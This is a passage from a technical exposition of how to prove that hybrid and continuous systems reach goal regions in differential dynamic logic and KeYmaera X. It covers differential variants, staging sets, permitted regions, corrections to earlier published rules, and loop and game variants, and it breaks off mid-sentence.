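Let w = u² + v² be the squared distance from the center. Its Lie derivative is −2w, because the products of u and v cancel. Suppose the system starts on the circle w = 1 and the goal is the disk w ≤ 1/4. The variant is p = 1/4 − w, and ṗ = 2w is more than 1/2 everywhere outside the goal, so ε = 1/2 works. Since p starts at −3/4 and has to reach 0, the deadline is 3/2 time units. The equations are linear, so they have a global solution by GEx, which completes the proof. The exact solution, w = e^(−2t), reaches 1/4 at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

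The proof would fail if the goal were the center itself. The rate 2w is positive everywhere else, but it tends to zero as the solution approaches the center. Tan and Platzer note that the spiral never reaches the center in finite time.

### Exact targets and starts in the wrong direction

Tan and Platzer set the linear spiral a harder goal, a square ring of points where the larger of |u| and |v| is between 1/4 and 1/2. Reaching the disk w ≤ 1/4 does not prove that the spiral reaches the ring, because part of the disk lies in the ring's hole. But the whole circle w = 1/4 is part of the ring, and because w changes continuously, it must equal 1/4 at some moment if it falls from 1 to below 1/4.

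The equational variant rule makes this argument reusable. If p ≤ 0 at the start and ṗ ≥ ε while p < 0, the solution reaches a state where p is exactly 0. If p = 0 implies P, the solution reaches P. The rule requires p ≤ 0 at the start because a system that begins with p > 0 may move farther away from p = 0. For the spiral, the whole proof is that the clock passes 3/2, so the solution reaches w ≤ 1/4, so it reaches w = 1/4, so it reaches the ring. The faulty 2010 rule from the previous section was this same rule without the existence requirement.

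Some systems first move away from the goal and still reach it. Take a car that is 1 meter short of the goal and rolling backward at 2 meters per second, while its engine accelerates it forward at 1 meter per second squared. With p as the position relative to the goal, ṗ is the velocity, which is negative at first, so the basic rule fails. The second Lie derivative of p is the acceleration, which is always 1. Integrating twice gives

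p = −1 − 2t + t²/2,

which becomes positive after about 4.45 seconds.

Tan and Platzer derive a general rule from this idea, which requires only that some higher Lie derivative of p, say the k-th, is at least ε while the goal is unreached. Integrating k times bounds p from below by a polynomial in t whose leading term, εtᵏ/k!, eventually outgrows the others regardless of the lower derivatives' initial values. The deadline now depends on those initial values as well, and the solution must again exist until that deadline.

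### Staging sets

The basic rule does not work for the running example x' = x² + u, even with a strong constant input such as u = −2. The natural variant is p = 0.1 − x, with ṗ = 2 − x². The rule requires ṗ ≥ ε at every state outside the goal, but ṗ = −2 at x = 2. Starting at x ≤ 1 does not help, because the rule discards assumptions about the initial state, since those assumptions might fail later. To use them, a proof has to establish where the solution stays until it reaches the goal.

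A staging set S is a region that the solution can leave only by entering the goal P. In dL this is the box formula

[x' = f(x) & ¬P] S.

The idea comes from Sogokon and Jackson. Tan and Platzer describe such sets as "leaky invariants". The staging set rule SP also requires p ≤ 0 and ṗ ≥ ε everywhere in S, and it assumes global solutions. If the solution stayed in S forever, p would eventually rise above 0, contradicting p ≤ 0. So the solution must leave S, and it can leave only through the goal. The derivation uses K⟨&⟩ twice, first to show that the solution leaves S and then to show that it has reached P when it does.

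The main gain is that p has to make progress only inside S. It also no longer has to describe the goal, so a complicated goal can have a simple variant, as long as S connects the two.

The rule is easier to use if S is bounded. This version, which Tan and Platzer call SP_b, drops the condition p ≤ 0 because a polynomial stays below some number p₁ on a bounded set. It also drops the assumption of global solutions, because BEx guarantees that the solution either lasts as long as necessary or leaves S. The deadline for leaving S is (p₁ − p₀)/ε. The premises left to prove are the staging formula and ṗ ≥ ε in S.

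If S is also closed, meaning that it contains its boundary, the rule SP_c requires only the strict inequality ṗ > 0, and the user doesn't have to name a rate. A closed and bounded set in this setting is called compact, and a continuous function on a nonempty compact set has a smallest value, which it takes at some point of the set. If ṗ is positive at every point of S, its smallest value is therefore positive and can serve as ε.

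The set must be both closed and bounded. In the quiet loop, the states between start and goal form the set 0.1 < x ≤ 1. This set is bounded, and the distance to the goal shrinks everywhere in it, but the solution never leaves. The set is not closed because it omits the boundary point 0.1, where the rate drops to zero. Adding that point makes the set compact, but ṗ > 0 fails there.

For a set that is closed but unbounded, consider

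u' = −u, v' = v, z' = u, starting at u = v = 1 and z = 0, with the goal z ≥ 2.

The product uv stays equal to 1. Let S be the set of states with uv = 1, u > 0 and 0 ≤ z ≤ 2. S is closed, and z increases everywhere in it because u is positive. But z = 1 − e^(−t) never reaches 1. As v goes to infinity, u shrinks toward zero, so the rate at which z increases has no minimum on S.

The arrival proof for the nonlinear spiral in the previous section fits this pattern, with the ring 1 ≤ w ≤ 2 as the staging set and w as the variant. The ring leaves out the disk w < 1/4, where w does not grow. Because the ring is compact, SP_c requires only that w grows everywhere on it, so the user does not have to work out the rate of 3/2 or the deadline of 2/3.

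### The running example with a constant input

The same rule proves arrival for the running example. Suppose that the controller holds u constant at some value between −3 and −1.5. The claim is

0.1 < x ≤ 1 ∧ −3 ≤ u ≤ −1.5 → ⟨x' = x² + u⟩ x ≤ 0.1.

Take the staging set 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the variant p = −x.

- **Staging.** While the goal is unreached, x > 0.1, so the solution cannot have left through the lower end. The barrier argument from the previous section rules out the upper end, x = 1.
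- **Progress.** Inside the interval, ṗ = −x² − u ≥ −1 + 1.5 = 0.5.
- **Duration.** The interval is bounded, so BEx supplies the existence proof.

In the worst case, p has to rise from −1 to −0.1, which takes at most 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 time units at a rate of at least 0.5. From x = 1, the exact arrival time is about 0.87 for u = −1.5 and about 0.35 for u = −3.

The proof never uses the lower limit u ≥ −3. The proof in the previous section used it to keep the solution in a fixed interval forever, but here the state's behavior after reaching the goal does not matter. The upper limit can also change. For any constant u < −1, the rate is at least −1 − u, which is a valid ε because u does not change during the motion. The system therefore reaches the goal for every such u, but no single deadline covers them all. For u = −1.001, the rule gives a deadline of 900 time units, although the system arrives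 from x = 1 after about 4. At u = −1, the system does not move from x = 1, so a useful deadline requires the controller's output to stay some distance below −1.

The claim covers a controller that holds one input u until arrival. A controller that takes a new reading every 0.03 seconds changes u many times on the way, so a proof has to add up the progress over many control cycles.

### Set Lyapunov functions

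In control theory, a Lyapunov function decreases along solutions, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Set Lyapunov functions use the same idea with the sign reversed. A single function p both keeps the solution in a bounded region and measures its progress, so the user does not have to prove a separate staging formula.

The rule needs a compact set K and an open goal P (one that contains none of its boundary points). The user proves that every state with p ≥ 0 lies in K, and that ṗ > 0 at every state of K outside P. Any solution that starts with p ≥ 0 then reaches P. It cannot cross to p < 0 before reaching P, because p would be 0 at the crossing and p is increasing there. The solution therefore stays in K until it reaches P. The part of K outside P is compact, because removing an open set from a compact set leaves a compact set, so SP_c proves that the solution reaches P.

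For the linear spiral, p = 1 − w works, with the unit disk as K and w < 1/4 as the goal. The proof only requires calculating ṗ = 2w, which is positive outside the goal, and it covers every start in the unit disk at once. For the running example, p = (1 − x)(x + 2) also works. It is nonnegative exactly when −2 ≤ x ≤ 1, and its Lie derivative, (−2x − 1)(x² + u), is positive for 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 1 because both factors are negative there.

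The published version of this rule required K only to be closed. Tan and Platzer point out that its proofs seem to rely on compactness without stating it. They also reject a remark from 2007 that a related argument works without bounded sets. Three of the five earlier lines of work that they re-derive needed a correction even for goals without a domain constraint, and each error came from overlooking blow-up.

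### Goals made of several inequalities

Many practical goals combine conditions, such as a vehicle being both close to its target and slow. Proving that the system reaches each condition separately is not enough, because it may satisfy them at different times. For example, a point (u, v) that circles the origin at distance 1 reaches u ≥ 0.9 and later v ≥ 0.9, but never satisfies both at once.

Tan and Platzer illustrate the problem with u' = −u and the goal −1 ≤ u ≤ 1. The goal consists of two inequalities, p = 1 − u ≥ 0 and q = u + 1 ≥ 0. One could combine them into min(p, q) ≥ 0 and use the minimum as the variant, but the minimum has a kink where p = q, and dL does not admit terms without a derivative. Their rule avoids the minimum by comparing p and q directly. At every state outside the goal:

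- where p < q, p must rise faster than ε;
- where q < p, q must rise faster than ε;
- where p = q, both must.

The condition farther from being satisfied has to improve. In the example, ε = 1 works. If u > 1, p is the smaller quantity and rises at a rate of u, which is more than 1. If u < −1, q is the smaller quantity and rises at a rate of −u, which is also more than 1. p and q are equal only at u = 0, which is already in the goal.

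If satisfying either inequality is enough, the requirement is reversed, so the one closer to being satisfied must improve. If they are equally close, it is enough for either to improve. Nesting these two patterns covers every goal built from polynomial inequalities with "and" and "or".

### Arrival proofs in KeYmaera X

All these rules follow from a few axioms, so KeYmaera X can implement them as tactics, which are proof procedures outside the trusted kernel. A tactic that applied the faulty 2010 rule could not finish because the existence proof would be missing.

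The user can leave the choice of ε to the prover. Whether some ε > 0 satisfies ṗ ≥ ε at every state with p < 0 is a question about real numbers that an algorithm can decide. Finding a suitable value takes more computation than checking one, so the user can also supply a value.

Facts proved earlier can help with this search. In a safety proof, the user can add a known fact C to the domain constraint. Doing the same in a diamond formula makes the proof harder, because the solution must then also stay in C on its way to the goal. KeYmaera X instead adds C to the box formulas that come up during the arrival proof. In the running example, if the user has already proved that x never exceeds 1, the basic rule works without a staging set, with p = 0.1 − x and ε = 0.5. The global existence proof from the previous section shows that the solution lasts long enough.

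Tan and Platzer timed their proofs on a laptop and averaged the results over five runs. For their own examples, they compared a manual proof that follows the derivation on paper with one that relies on automation.

| Arrival property | User steps, manual / automatic | Kernel steps, manual / automatic | Seconds, manual / automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral reaches the square ring | 29 / 5 | 3,958 / 3,501 | 3.3 / 3.0 |
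| Nonlinear spiral reaches w ≥ 2 within the ring | 50 / 20 | 5,549 / 6,141 | 1.7 / 2.0 |
| u' = −u reaches −1 ≤ u ≤ 1 | 28 / 1 | 1,747 / 2,571 | 0.6 / 1.0 |
| Sogokon and Jackson, example 11 | – / 50 | – / 11,272 | – / 9.1 |
| Sogokon and Jackson, example 12 | – / 19 | – / 4,818 | – / 1.4 |
| Sogokon and Jackson, example 15 | – / 1 | – / 4,781 | – / 1.7 |
| Ground robot reaches its goal position | – / 34 | – / 8,159 | – / 2.2 |
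| Ground robot reaches its speed range | – / 37 | – / 10,521 | – / 3.0 |

As with the existence proofs, the automation usually requires fewer user steps but more computing time. The exception in the table is the linear spiral, where the automatic proof was also slightly faster because the existence proofs for linear equations are well tuned. The slowest entry, example 11, includes proofs of two arrival properties of the same system. These models are small, with few variables, and the times include only the prover's run of a finished proof, not the time a person spends looking for a variant or a staging set.

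The two robot entries come from a case study of a ground robot that drives along circular arcs toward waypoints. Ishii adapted the same model for the Autoware controller in 2026. Several tactics in the original proofs no longer exist in recent releases of KeYmaera X, so Ishii redid the proofs from scratch in version 5.1.2. The arrival proof has three cases. A vehicle that is too slow first accelerates into the target speed range, and one that is too fast first brakes into it. For a vehicle already in the range, the proof uses a differential variant.

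The model's equations show where the minimum rate comes from. Let x be the distance by which the target lies ahead of the vehicle, y its offset to the side, v the speed and k the curvature of the path. Then

x' = v(ky − 1), y' = −vkx.

The squared distance to the target is x² + y², and its Lie derivative simplifies to −2vx. The curvature cancels, so steering doesn't directly affect how fast the squared distance shrinks. That rate depends only on the speed v and on x, which is how far ahead the target is. As x approaches zero, so does the rate, which is the same difficulty as in the quiet loop. Ishii's variant step therefore uses 2v₀xₜ, where v₀ is the speed at the start of the motion and xₜ is a positive number. A separate barrier argument proves that x stays above xₜ.

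## Staying inside the permitted region on the way to the goal

The arrival formulas of the previous section are still true if a robot reaches its charging station by driving through a wall. Adding a domain constraint Q to the diamond formula rules this out, because the solution must then satisfy Q up to and including the moment of arrival.

Adding the constraint Q to a true arrival formula can make it false. The linear spiral starts on the circle w = 1, where w is the squared distance from the center, and reaches the square ring between 1/4 and 1/2. Tan and Platzer add the constraint w ≠ 9/16, which forbids the circle of radius 3/4. The ring's farthest points from the center are its corners, where w = 1/2, so the whole goal lies inside the forbidden circle. Since w = e^(−2t) changes continuously, the solution must cross that circle before it reaches the ring. It crosses at t = ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29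 and cannot be in the ring before t ≈ 0.35. The constraint therefore makes the arrival formula false, even though the solution touches the forbidden circle only for an instant.

### Adding a region to a finished arrival proof

The simplest sound way to add a region is the axiom DR⟨·⟩, for domain refinement:

[x' = f(x) & R] Q → (⟨x' = f(x) & R⟩ P → ⟨x' = f(x) & Q⟩ P).

If the solution satisfies Q for as long as it stays in R, and it reaches P without leaving R, then it reaches P without leaving Q. When R = true, this means we can prove separately that the solution always stays in Q and that it reaches P. For example, the nonlinear spiral moves outward from w = 1, so w ≥ 1 always holds. Together with the earlier proof that the spiral reaches w ≥ 2, this shows that it gets there without entering the unit circle.

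With R = true, however, the axiom requires Q to hold after arrival too. Suppose the controller in the running example x' = x² + u holds u at −1.5, and the permitted region is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. From x = 1, the state enters the goal x ≤ 0.1 without leaving the region. It then keeps falling and settles near −1.22, outside the region. The safety formula [x' = x² + u] 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 is therefore false, even though the arrival formula is true.

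It seems enough to require Q only while the goal is unreached:

[x' = f(x) & R ∧ ¬P] Q → (⟨x' = f(x) & R⟩ P → ⟨x' = f(x) & Q⟩ P).

This version is unsound because the solution can leave Q at the instant it enters P. Let u' = 1, starting from u = 0, with the goal P being u > 1 and the region Q being u ≤ 1. The solution eventually reaches the goal, and until then u is at most 1, so it stays in the region. But no value of u satisfies both conditions, so the solution can never reach the goal inside the region.

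### The instant of entry

Whether this can happen depends on whether P and Q are closed or open, that is, whether they contain their boundaries. If a continuous solution is in an open set at some moment, it is also in the set for a short time before and after. If it is in a closed set at every moment before t, it is still in the set at t.

The axiom COR uses these facts to repair the unsound version. It applies when P and Q are either both open or both closed, and it also requires P to be false at the start:

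¬P ∧ [x' = f(x) & R ∧ ¬P] Q → (⟨x' = f(x) & R⟩ P → ⟨x' = f(x) & Q⟩ P).

To see why it is sound, let t be the end of the initial period in which P is false.

- **Both closed.** P must be true at t. Otherwise the solution would be in the open set ¬P, and P would stay false a little longer. Q holds at every moment before t and therefore also at t, so the solution is in both sets at that moment.
- **Both open.** P is still false at t, since otherwise it would already have been true slightly earlier. The box formula therefore covers t itself, so Q holds at t and for a short time afterward. P becomes true within that time.

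The equation u' = 1, started from u = 0, shows all four combinations. In each row, Q holds for as long as P is false.

| Goal P | Region Q | Does the solution reach P inside Q? |
|---|---|---|
| u ≥ 1, closed | u ≤ 1, closed | yes, at u = 1 |
| u > 1, open | u < 2, open | yes, for example at u = 1.5 |
| u > 1, open | u ≤ 1, closed | no |
| u ≥ 1, closed | u < 1, open | no |

Tan and Platzer give a less obvious example with the nonlinear spiral. The ring 1 ≤ w ≤ 2 and the goal w ≥ 2 are both closed, so COR proves that the spiral reaches the goal without leaving the ring. Changing the region to 1 ≤ w < 2 makes the statement false from every start, because the region and the goal no longer share a point. Without a domain constraint, the smaller ring still works as a staging set, because the rule SP_b needs a bounded set but not a closed one. That proof does not imply that the spiral is still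 in the smaller ring when it reaches the goal.

The axiom SAR needs no condition on boundaries, but it gives the proof less to work with:

[x' = f(x) & R ∧ ¬(P ∧ Q)] Q → (⟨x' = f(x) & R⟩ P → ⟨x' = f(x) & Q⟩ P).

Here the proof may assume only that the solution has not yet been in P and Q together. A state in P but outside Q satisfies this assumption, so the box formula has to rule it out. In the example with u > 1 and u ≤ 1, no state is in both sets, so the assumption is always true. The proof would have to show [u' = 1] u ≤ 1, which is false.

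SAR relies on Q being a formula of real arithmetic. For a short time after any moment, a solution of a polynomial differential equation stays either entirely inside or entirely outside the set such a formula defines, so it cannot switch in and out infinitely often during that time.

If every state in P is also in Q, then P ∧ Q is the same as P, and the premise of SAR becomes the premise of the unsound version. The shortcut is therefore safe whenever the goal lies inside the permitted region. In the running example, replacing the goal x ≤ 0.1 with 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.1 is enough to make the shortcut safe.

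The axiom CR requires the region Q to be closed but puts no condition on the boundary of the goal P. As in COR, P must be false at the start. Until the solution reaches the goal, it must stay in the interior of Q, which is Q without its boundary. For example, if the region is 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and the goal is x < 0.1, with u between −3 and −1.5 as before, COR does not apply because the region is closed and the goal is open. But from a start with 0.1 < x ≤ 1, x stays between 0.1 and 1 until it enters the goal. This keeps it in the interior of the region, so CR proves that it reaches the goal within the region. With the region 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 2, the proof fails, as it should, because the solution reaches the boundary point 0.1 before it enters the goal.

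### Variant rules with a permitted region

These axioms extend the arrival rules of the previous section. For a goal p ≥ 0 and a closed region Q, the differential variant rule has two premises:

- [x' = f(x) & p < 0] Q, which keeps the solution in the region until arrival;
- p < 0, Q ⊢ ṗ ≥ ε, which guarantees progress.

The rule also requires p < 0 at the start and a proof of global solutions. For an open goal p > 0, the region must also be open, and p ≤ 0 replaces p < 0 throughout. COR comes after the existence and progress arguments, so those arguments need not account for boundaries.

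The region can even make the progress argument easier, because the second premise assumes Q. In the running example with the region x ≤ 1, this assumption gives the rate of 0.5, and the barrier argument at x = 1 proves the first premise. The state therefore reaches 0.1 without exceeding 1.

If a set Lyapunov function p is positive at the start, the same premises as before also prove that the system stays in the region p > 0 until it reaches the goal. For example, with p = (1 − x)(x + 2) and the open goal x < 0.1, every start with 0.1 < x < 1 reaches the goal while staying strictly between −2 and 1. This result excludes the start x = 1 because p is zero there.

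The staging set rule uses SAR, so it works for open, closed and mixed sets. The staging set S must lie inside Q, and the solution may leave S only by entering the intersection of P and Q. The other conditions, including the requirement that solutions be global, are the same as in the rule without a permitted region. Tan and Platzer also combined this rule with compact staging sets and higher Lie derivatives, which removes the need for global solutions.

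### What was wrong with the published rules

Tan and Platzer re-derived five lines of work, four of which need a correction when there is a permitted region. The exception is the staging set rule from Sogokon and Jackson's *Direct formal verification of liveness properties in continuous and hybrid dynamical systems* (2015).

Ankur Taly and Ashish Tiwari's 2010 rule for switching controllers did not account for solutions that blow up in finite time. In the counterexample u' = u², v' = 1, u can become infinite before v reaches its goal. Adding a permitted region to the rule does not remove this problem. Tan and Platzer repaired the rule in their 2019 conference paper by requiring the differential equation to be globally Lipschitz. The later version accepts any proof that solutions exist for all time, so it covers more systems.

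The same system is a counterexample to the set Lyapunov rule in a 2010 paper by Stefan Ratschan and Zhikun She, which required K only to be closed. Let p = v + 1, let K be the half-plane v ≥ −1, and let the goal be v > 2. K is closed and p grows at a rate of 1 everywhere, but the solution starting from u = 1, v = 0 again blows up before reaching the goal. This can happen because K is unbounded, and therefore not compact, so u can go to infinity while the solution stays in K.

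Platzer's 2010 rule for differential variants did not assume that the goal is false at the start. Suppose u' = 1, the region is u ≤ 1, the goal is u ≥ 0, and the solution starts at u = 2. The old rule requires that the solution satisfy u ≤ 1 while u ≤ 0, which is trivially true, and that u rise at a positive rate, which it does. The rule therefore proves that the solution reaches the goal within the region, but the solution starts outside the region and never enters it. Assuming the goal is false at the start rules this out, because the box formula then covers the starting state and forces it to lie in the region. The old rule also ignored boundaries, so it wrongly proves that a solution can reach u > 1 within u ≤ 1. Sogokon and Jackson had already pointed out its problem with open goals.

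The hardest error to spot is checking conditions on too small a set. Stephen Prajna and Anders Rantzer published arrival conditions in 2005 and 2007 that use a function B that must decrease along solutions. B must also be negative at every starting point and positive on the part of the region's boundary that does not belong to the goal's boundary. The idea is that a solution starting with B < 0 can never reach a point where B > 0, so it can leave the region only through the goal.

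Tan and Platzer's counterexample is a point that moves straight up at constant speed: u' = 0, v' = 1. The sets are

- region: u² + v² < 5 and v ≠ 0;
- goal: u² + v² < 5 and v > 0;
- start: u² + (v + 1)² < 1/2.

The region is a disk with a forbidden horizontal line through its middle. The goal is the upper half, and the start is a small disk in the lower half. All three sets are bounded and open, as the 2005 conditions require. Let B = −v + u² − 2. The conditions can be checked one by one:

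1. In the starting disk, u² is less than 1/2 − (v + 1)², so B is less than −v − 3/2 − (v + 1)². The largest value of this expression is −1/4, at v = −3/2, so B is negative at every start.
2. The boundary of the region consists of the circle and the line v = 0. The boundary of the goal consists of the upper half of the circle and the same line. Removing the goal's boundary leaves only the lower half of the circle. There u² = 5 − v², so B = 3 − v − v². For v between −√5 and 0, the smallest value is √5 − 2 ≈ 0.24, so B is positive.
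3. The Lie derivative of B is −1 everywhere, so B decreases.

All the conditions hold, yet no solution reaches the goal within the region. The point starting at (0, −1) is on the forbidden line after exactly one time unit, before it enters the upper half. The check does not cover the line because the line is part of both boundaries. B is −2 at (0, 0), where this point crosses the line, so a check that included the line would have failed.

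Tan and Platzer's corrected rule instead requires the solution to stay in the region until it is in both the region and the goal. The crossing at v = 0 violates that premise. Here the goal lies entirely inside the region, so requiring the solution to be in both at the end does not help if a proof fails to check the whole path.

The 2007 version also allowed closed regions, which makes an even simpler failure possible. If the region is the closed unit disk and the goal is its interior, their boundaries coincide, so no boundary points are left to check. Yet a point that starts at the top of the disk and moves upward leaves the region immediately.

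*Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022), a set of computer-checked proofs about chemical reactions, cites these errors as a reason to use a prover. It notes that many of the techniques it uses had unsound predecessors, and describes this as unacceptable for safety-critical systems.

### Side conditions that a prover can check

For a controller that has to avoid obstacles, the choice between < and ≤ can decide whether a proof is valid. KeYmaera X uses the form of a formula to check whether it describes an open, closed or compact set. Formulas built with "and" and "or" describe open sets if they use only <, > and ≠, and closed sets if they use only ≤, ≥ and =. A closed set is also compact if its formula bounds the sum of the squares of the variables. Only variables that the differential equation changes matter for these checks, so the formula may also contain a control input that stays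 constant during the motion.

The check can reject a valid case such as x < 1 ∧ x ≤ 2, which describes an open set but mixes the two kinds of inequality. An algorithm can decide the question exactly, but this takes much more computation. For CR, KeYmaera X forms a safe approximation of the interior by replacing each ≤ with < and each ≥ with >. It also lets the user assume Q while proving that the solution satisfies this stricter formula.

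Suppose a robot has to stay at least 1 meter from a pillar and come within 0.2 meters of a charging station. If the engineer writes these conditions with ≥ and ≤, the permitted region and the goal are both closed, and COR applies. If the engineer writes "more than 1 meter" instead, the permitted region becomes open while the goal stays closed, and the prover rejects COR. The robot may still arrive safely, especially if the station is far from the pillar. The engineer can either use SAR or change the goal to "less than 0.2 meters", a change that makes no practical difference to the robot.

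Control theorists call this kind of task reach-avoid, and recent work on systems with random disturbances has to make the same choice. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, defines success as reaching the target while remaining in the safe set until then. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) requires both sets to be open, so touching the safe set's boundary counts as leaving it. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) requires them to be open and bounded. The last two papers place the target inside the safe set and study systems that move in discrete steps, where a state can jump over a thin obstacle that a continuous solution would have to cross.

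## From one differential equation to a repeating control loop

The arrival proofs so far cover a single differential equation whose control input stays the same until the goal. In a sampled loop, the input may change at every reading. Suppose that in the running example the controller may pick any u between −3 and −1.5 each time. The hybrid program is then

( u := ∗; ?(−3 ≤ u ≤ −1.5); t := 0; { x' = x² + u, t' = 1 & t ≤ T } )∗

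with a start in 0.1 < x ≤ 1 and the goal x ≤ 0.1 as before.

### What a diamond in front of the loop means

The formula ⟨loop⟩ x ≤ 0.1 is true if at least one run of the loop ends in the goal. A run depends on the value of u at each reading, the length of each cycle and the number of cycles. Platzer points out in *Hybrid Systems & Games* that a hybrid program resolves all these choices the same way, and under a diamond, one combination that ends in the goal makes the formula true.

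As with Ishii's particle, the formula can be true even when the range allows a bad controller. If we widen the range to −3 ≤ u ≤ 0, the formula stays true because choosing u = −3 reaches the goal. But the wider range also allows u = 0 at every reading, and then a state that starts at x = 1 blows up at t = 1.

Favorable timing can hide a controller's failure just as easily. Suppose a controller alternates between u = −3 and u = 3. With cycles of 0.1 time units, x goes from 1 down to about 0.78 and then up to about 1.18, farther from the goal than it started. The diamond formula is still true, because in some run the first cycle lasts long enough for x to reach the goal. Only the free choice of the number of cycles is harmless, since x may reach the goal after any number of them.

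Adding the test ?t = T after the differential equation removes the favorable timing, because it discards every run that cuts a cycle short. But runs now end only at readings, so the formula does not count a visit to the goal that begins and ends between two readings. From x = 0.2 with u = −3 and T = 0.1, the state is at about −0.1 at the next reading and has already passed through the region 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.1. The goal x ≤ 0.1 avoids this because the state cannot rise back above 0.1 under any permitted input.

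To remove the favorable choice of u, quantify over all permitted values before the plant moves:

∀u ( −3 ≤ u ≤ −1.5 → ⟨t := 0; { x' = x² + u, t' = 1 & t ≤ T }; ?t = T⟩ P ).

This formula is true if, for every permitted u the controller can pick, the plant completes the cycle and ends in P. A blow-up during the cycle makes the formula false because no run then reaches t = T.

But the formula covers only one cycle, and dL has no way to put "for every u" inside a loop under a diamond. Nesting the formula 18 times would cover 18 cycles, but this is clumsy and requires knowing the number of cycles in advance. The problem does not arise if the controller is a known function, u := g(x), and the period is fixed. Each cycle then has at most one run, so the number of cycles is the only choice left under the diamond.

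### The variant rule for loops

David Harel, Albert Meyer and Vaughan Pratt introduced a rule for proving diamond formulas about ordinary program loops in 1977. Platzer (2013), in *Game Proofs & Separations*, gives the version for hybrid programs. The user supplies a formula p(n), where n is a real number that does not occur in the program α, and proves three premises:

1. At the start, p(n) holds for some n.
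2. If p(n) holds and n > 0, then ⟨α⟩ p(n − 1) holds.
3. If p(n) holds and n ≤ 0, then the goal Q holds.

The conclusion is that ⟨α∗⟩ Q holds at the start. Each pass lowers n by 1, so n reaches zero or less after finitely many passes. The decrease could be any other positive constant, but it must be the same for every pass.

Platzer's example is the loop (x := x − 1)∗, which starts with x ≥ 0 and must reach x < 1. Here p(n) is x < n + 1. This holds for some n at the start, it still holds if x and n both drop by 1, and when n ≤ 0 it implies x < 1.

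For the running example with a fixed period of T = 0.1, take

p(n) ≡ −2 ≤ x ≤ 1 ∧ x ≤ 0.1 + 0.05n.

- **Start.** With n = 18, the last condition is x ≤ 1, which every permitted start satisfies.
- **One cycle.** The interval from −2 to 1 traps the state for every permitted u, so the solution lasts through the cycle. While x is between 0 and 1, it falls at a rate of at least 0.5, which makes at least 0.05 per cycle. If x drops below 0 during the cycle, it stays below 0 and therefore below the new bound.
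- **End.** If n ≤ 0, then x ≤ 0.1.

So 18 cycles suffice. They take 1.8 time units, which matches the deadline for a constant input. The bound is again loose, since even with the weakest input, u = −1.5, the state reaches the goal during the ninth cycle.

The second premise requires only that some run of the cycle makes progress, so a proof could pick u = −3 every time. The argument above works for every u in the range, so it proves more than the conclusion ⟨α∗⟩ x ≤ 0.1. Someone who reads only the theorem cannot tell whether its proof covers every u or only a chosen one.

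We can express the stronger result in dL by counting the cycles in a variable c and proving the box formula [α∗](c ≥ 18 → x ≤ 0.1), which covers every permitted action. But like the clock formula in the first section, this formula is also true if blow-up prevents any run from completing 18 cycles, so we must also prove that every cycle can run to its end.

### Ever shorter cycles

The fixed period is an idealization. Many models set only an upper limit on the cycle length, with the constraint t ≤ T. This is harmless in a safety proof, because the proof then covers more timings than the hardware produces.

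Whether the state reaches the goal can depend on who picks the length of each cycle. If every cycle may last zero time units, the controller can compute forever while the plant stands still. Requiring a positive length is not enough, because cycles of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on fit infinitely many readings into 0.2 time units. With u = −1.5 and a start at x = 1, the state never gets below about 0.88 during these cycles. Fitting infinitely many cycles into a finite time is called Zeno behavior. No real processor does this, but a model without a lower limit on the cycle length allows it.

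A test such as ?t ≥ 0.02 at the end of each cycle fixes this. Every cycle then lowers x by at least 0.01, so 90 cycles are enough however their lengths vary between 0.02 and 0.1. The lower limit plays the same role for loops as the minimum rate ε does for a differential variant. Without it, there is no constant decrease for the second premise of the loop rule. The loop can still reach its goal if the cycle lengths add up to enough time, as lengths of 0.1, 0.1/2, 0.1/3 and so on do even though they shrink toward zero.

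### Games between two players

Platzer (2014), in *Differential Game Logic*, extends dL so that a formula can assign each choice to one of two opposing players, Angel and Demon. The only new symbol is the dual operator ᵈ, which swaps the players' roles within αᵈ. Outside it, Angel chooses which branch to take, how long a differential equation runs and how many times a loop repeats. A player who fails a test on their own turn loses at once. The formula ⟨α⟩P means that Angel has a winning strategy, a way of making her choices that ends in P whatever Demon does. Without the dual operator, Demon has no choices and the formula has the same meaning as in dL.

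In the running example, Demon should choose both u and the cycle length s, because the goal has to be reached for all of them:

( (u := ∗; s := ∗; ?(−3 ≤ u ≤ −1.5 ∧ 0.02 ≤ s ≤ 0.1))ᵈ; t := 0; { x' = x² + u, t' = 1 }; ?t = s )∗

Angel only has to let the plant run until t = s and decide when to stop repeating. If this game is α∗, the formula ⟨α∗⟩ x ≤ 0.1 means that the state reaches the goal for every sequence of permitted inputs and cycle lengths. Angel's strategy is to play 90 rounds and stop.

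Angel runs the plant in the game above, so a blow-up counts against her. If Demon instead ran the differential equation and ended it when he liked, the plant would become a box formula, because ⟨αᵈ⟩P is equivalent to [α]P. Demon would then have no legal move if the solution blew up before the shortest permitted cycle was over, and Angel would win. Demon loses nothing by choosing s in advance, because the solution is unique and he learns nothing new while it runs.

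The axioms of the logic unfold one round of this game into

∀u ∀s ( −3 ≤ u ≤ −1.5 ∧ 0.02 ≤ s ≤ 0.1 → ⟨t := 0; { x' = x² + u, t' = 1 }; ?t = s⟩ P ),

which is the one-cycle formula from before with a variable period. The difference is that it can now stand inside a loop.

Games can also model a controller that has to react to an opponent. In one of Platzer's examples, two robots on a line start close together at equal speed. In each round, Demon's robot chooses to accelerate or brake, then Angel's robot does the same, and Demon decides how long they move and how many rounds they play. Angel can stay within distance 1 by copying Demon's choice. If she controlled the duration, she could win by always choosing zero, and the formula would prove nothing about her driving. (Platzer has also studied games in which the players act continuously during the motion.)

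### What the loop rules of game logic require

The variant rule remains sound for games. Its second premise then requires a strategy that lowers n by 1 in each round against every move by Demon. Platzer nevertheless considers the rule unnecessary and not particularly useful for games, because Angel can sometimes be sure of winning without any advance limit on the number of rounds. In the game

( (x := x + 1; (x' = 1)ᵈ) ∪ x := x − 1 )∗ with the goal 0 ≤ x < 1,

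suppose x starts at −0.5. Angel takes the first option, and Demon can then let x grow to any size he likes. Afterward she subtracts 1 until x is in the goal. She always wins, but the number of rounds depends on Demon's move, so no n chosen at the start is large enough.

Platzer's alternative uses the axiom

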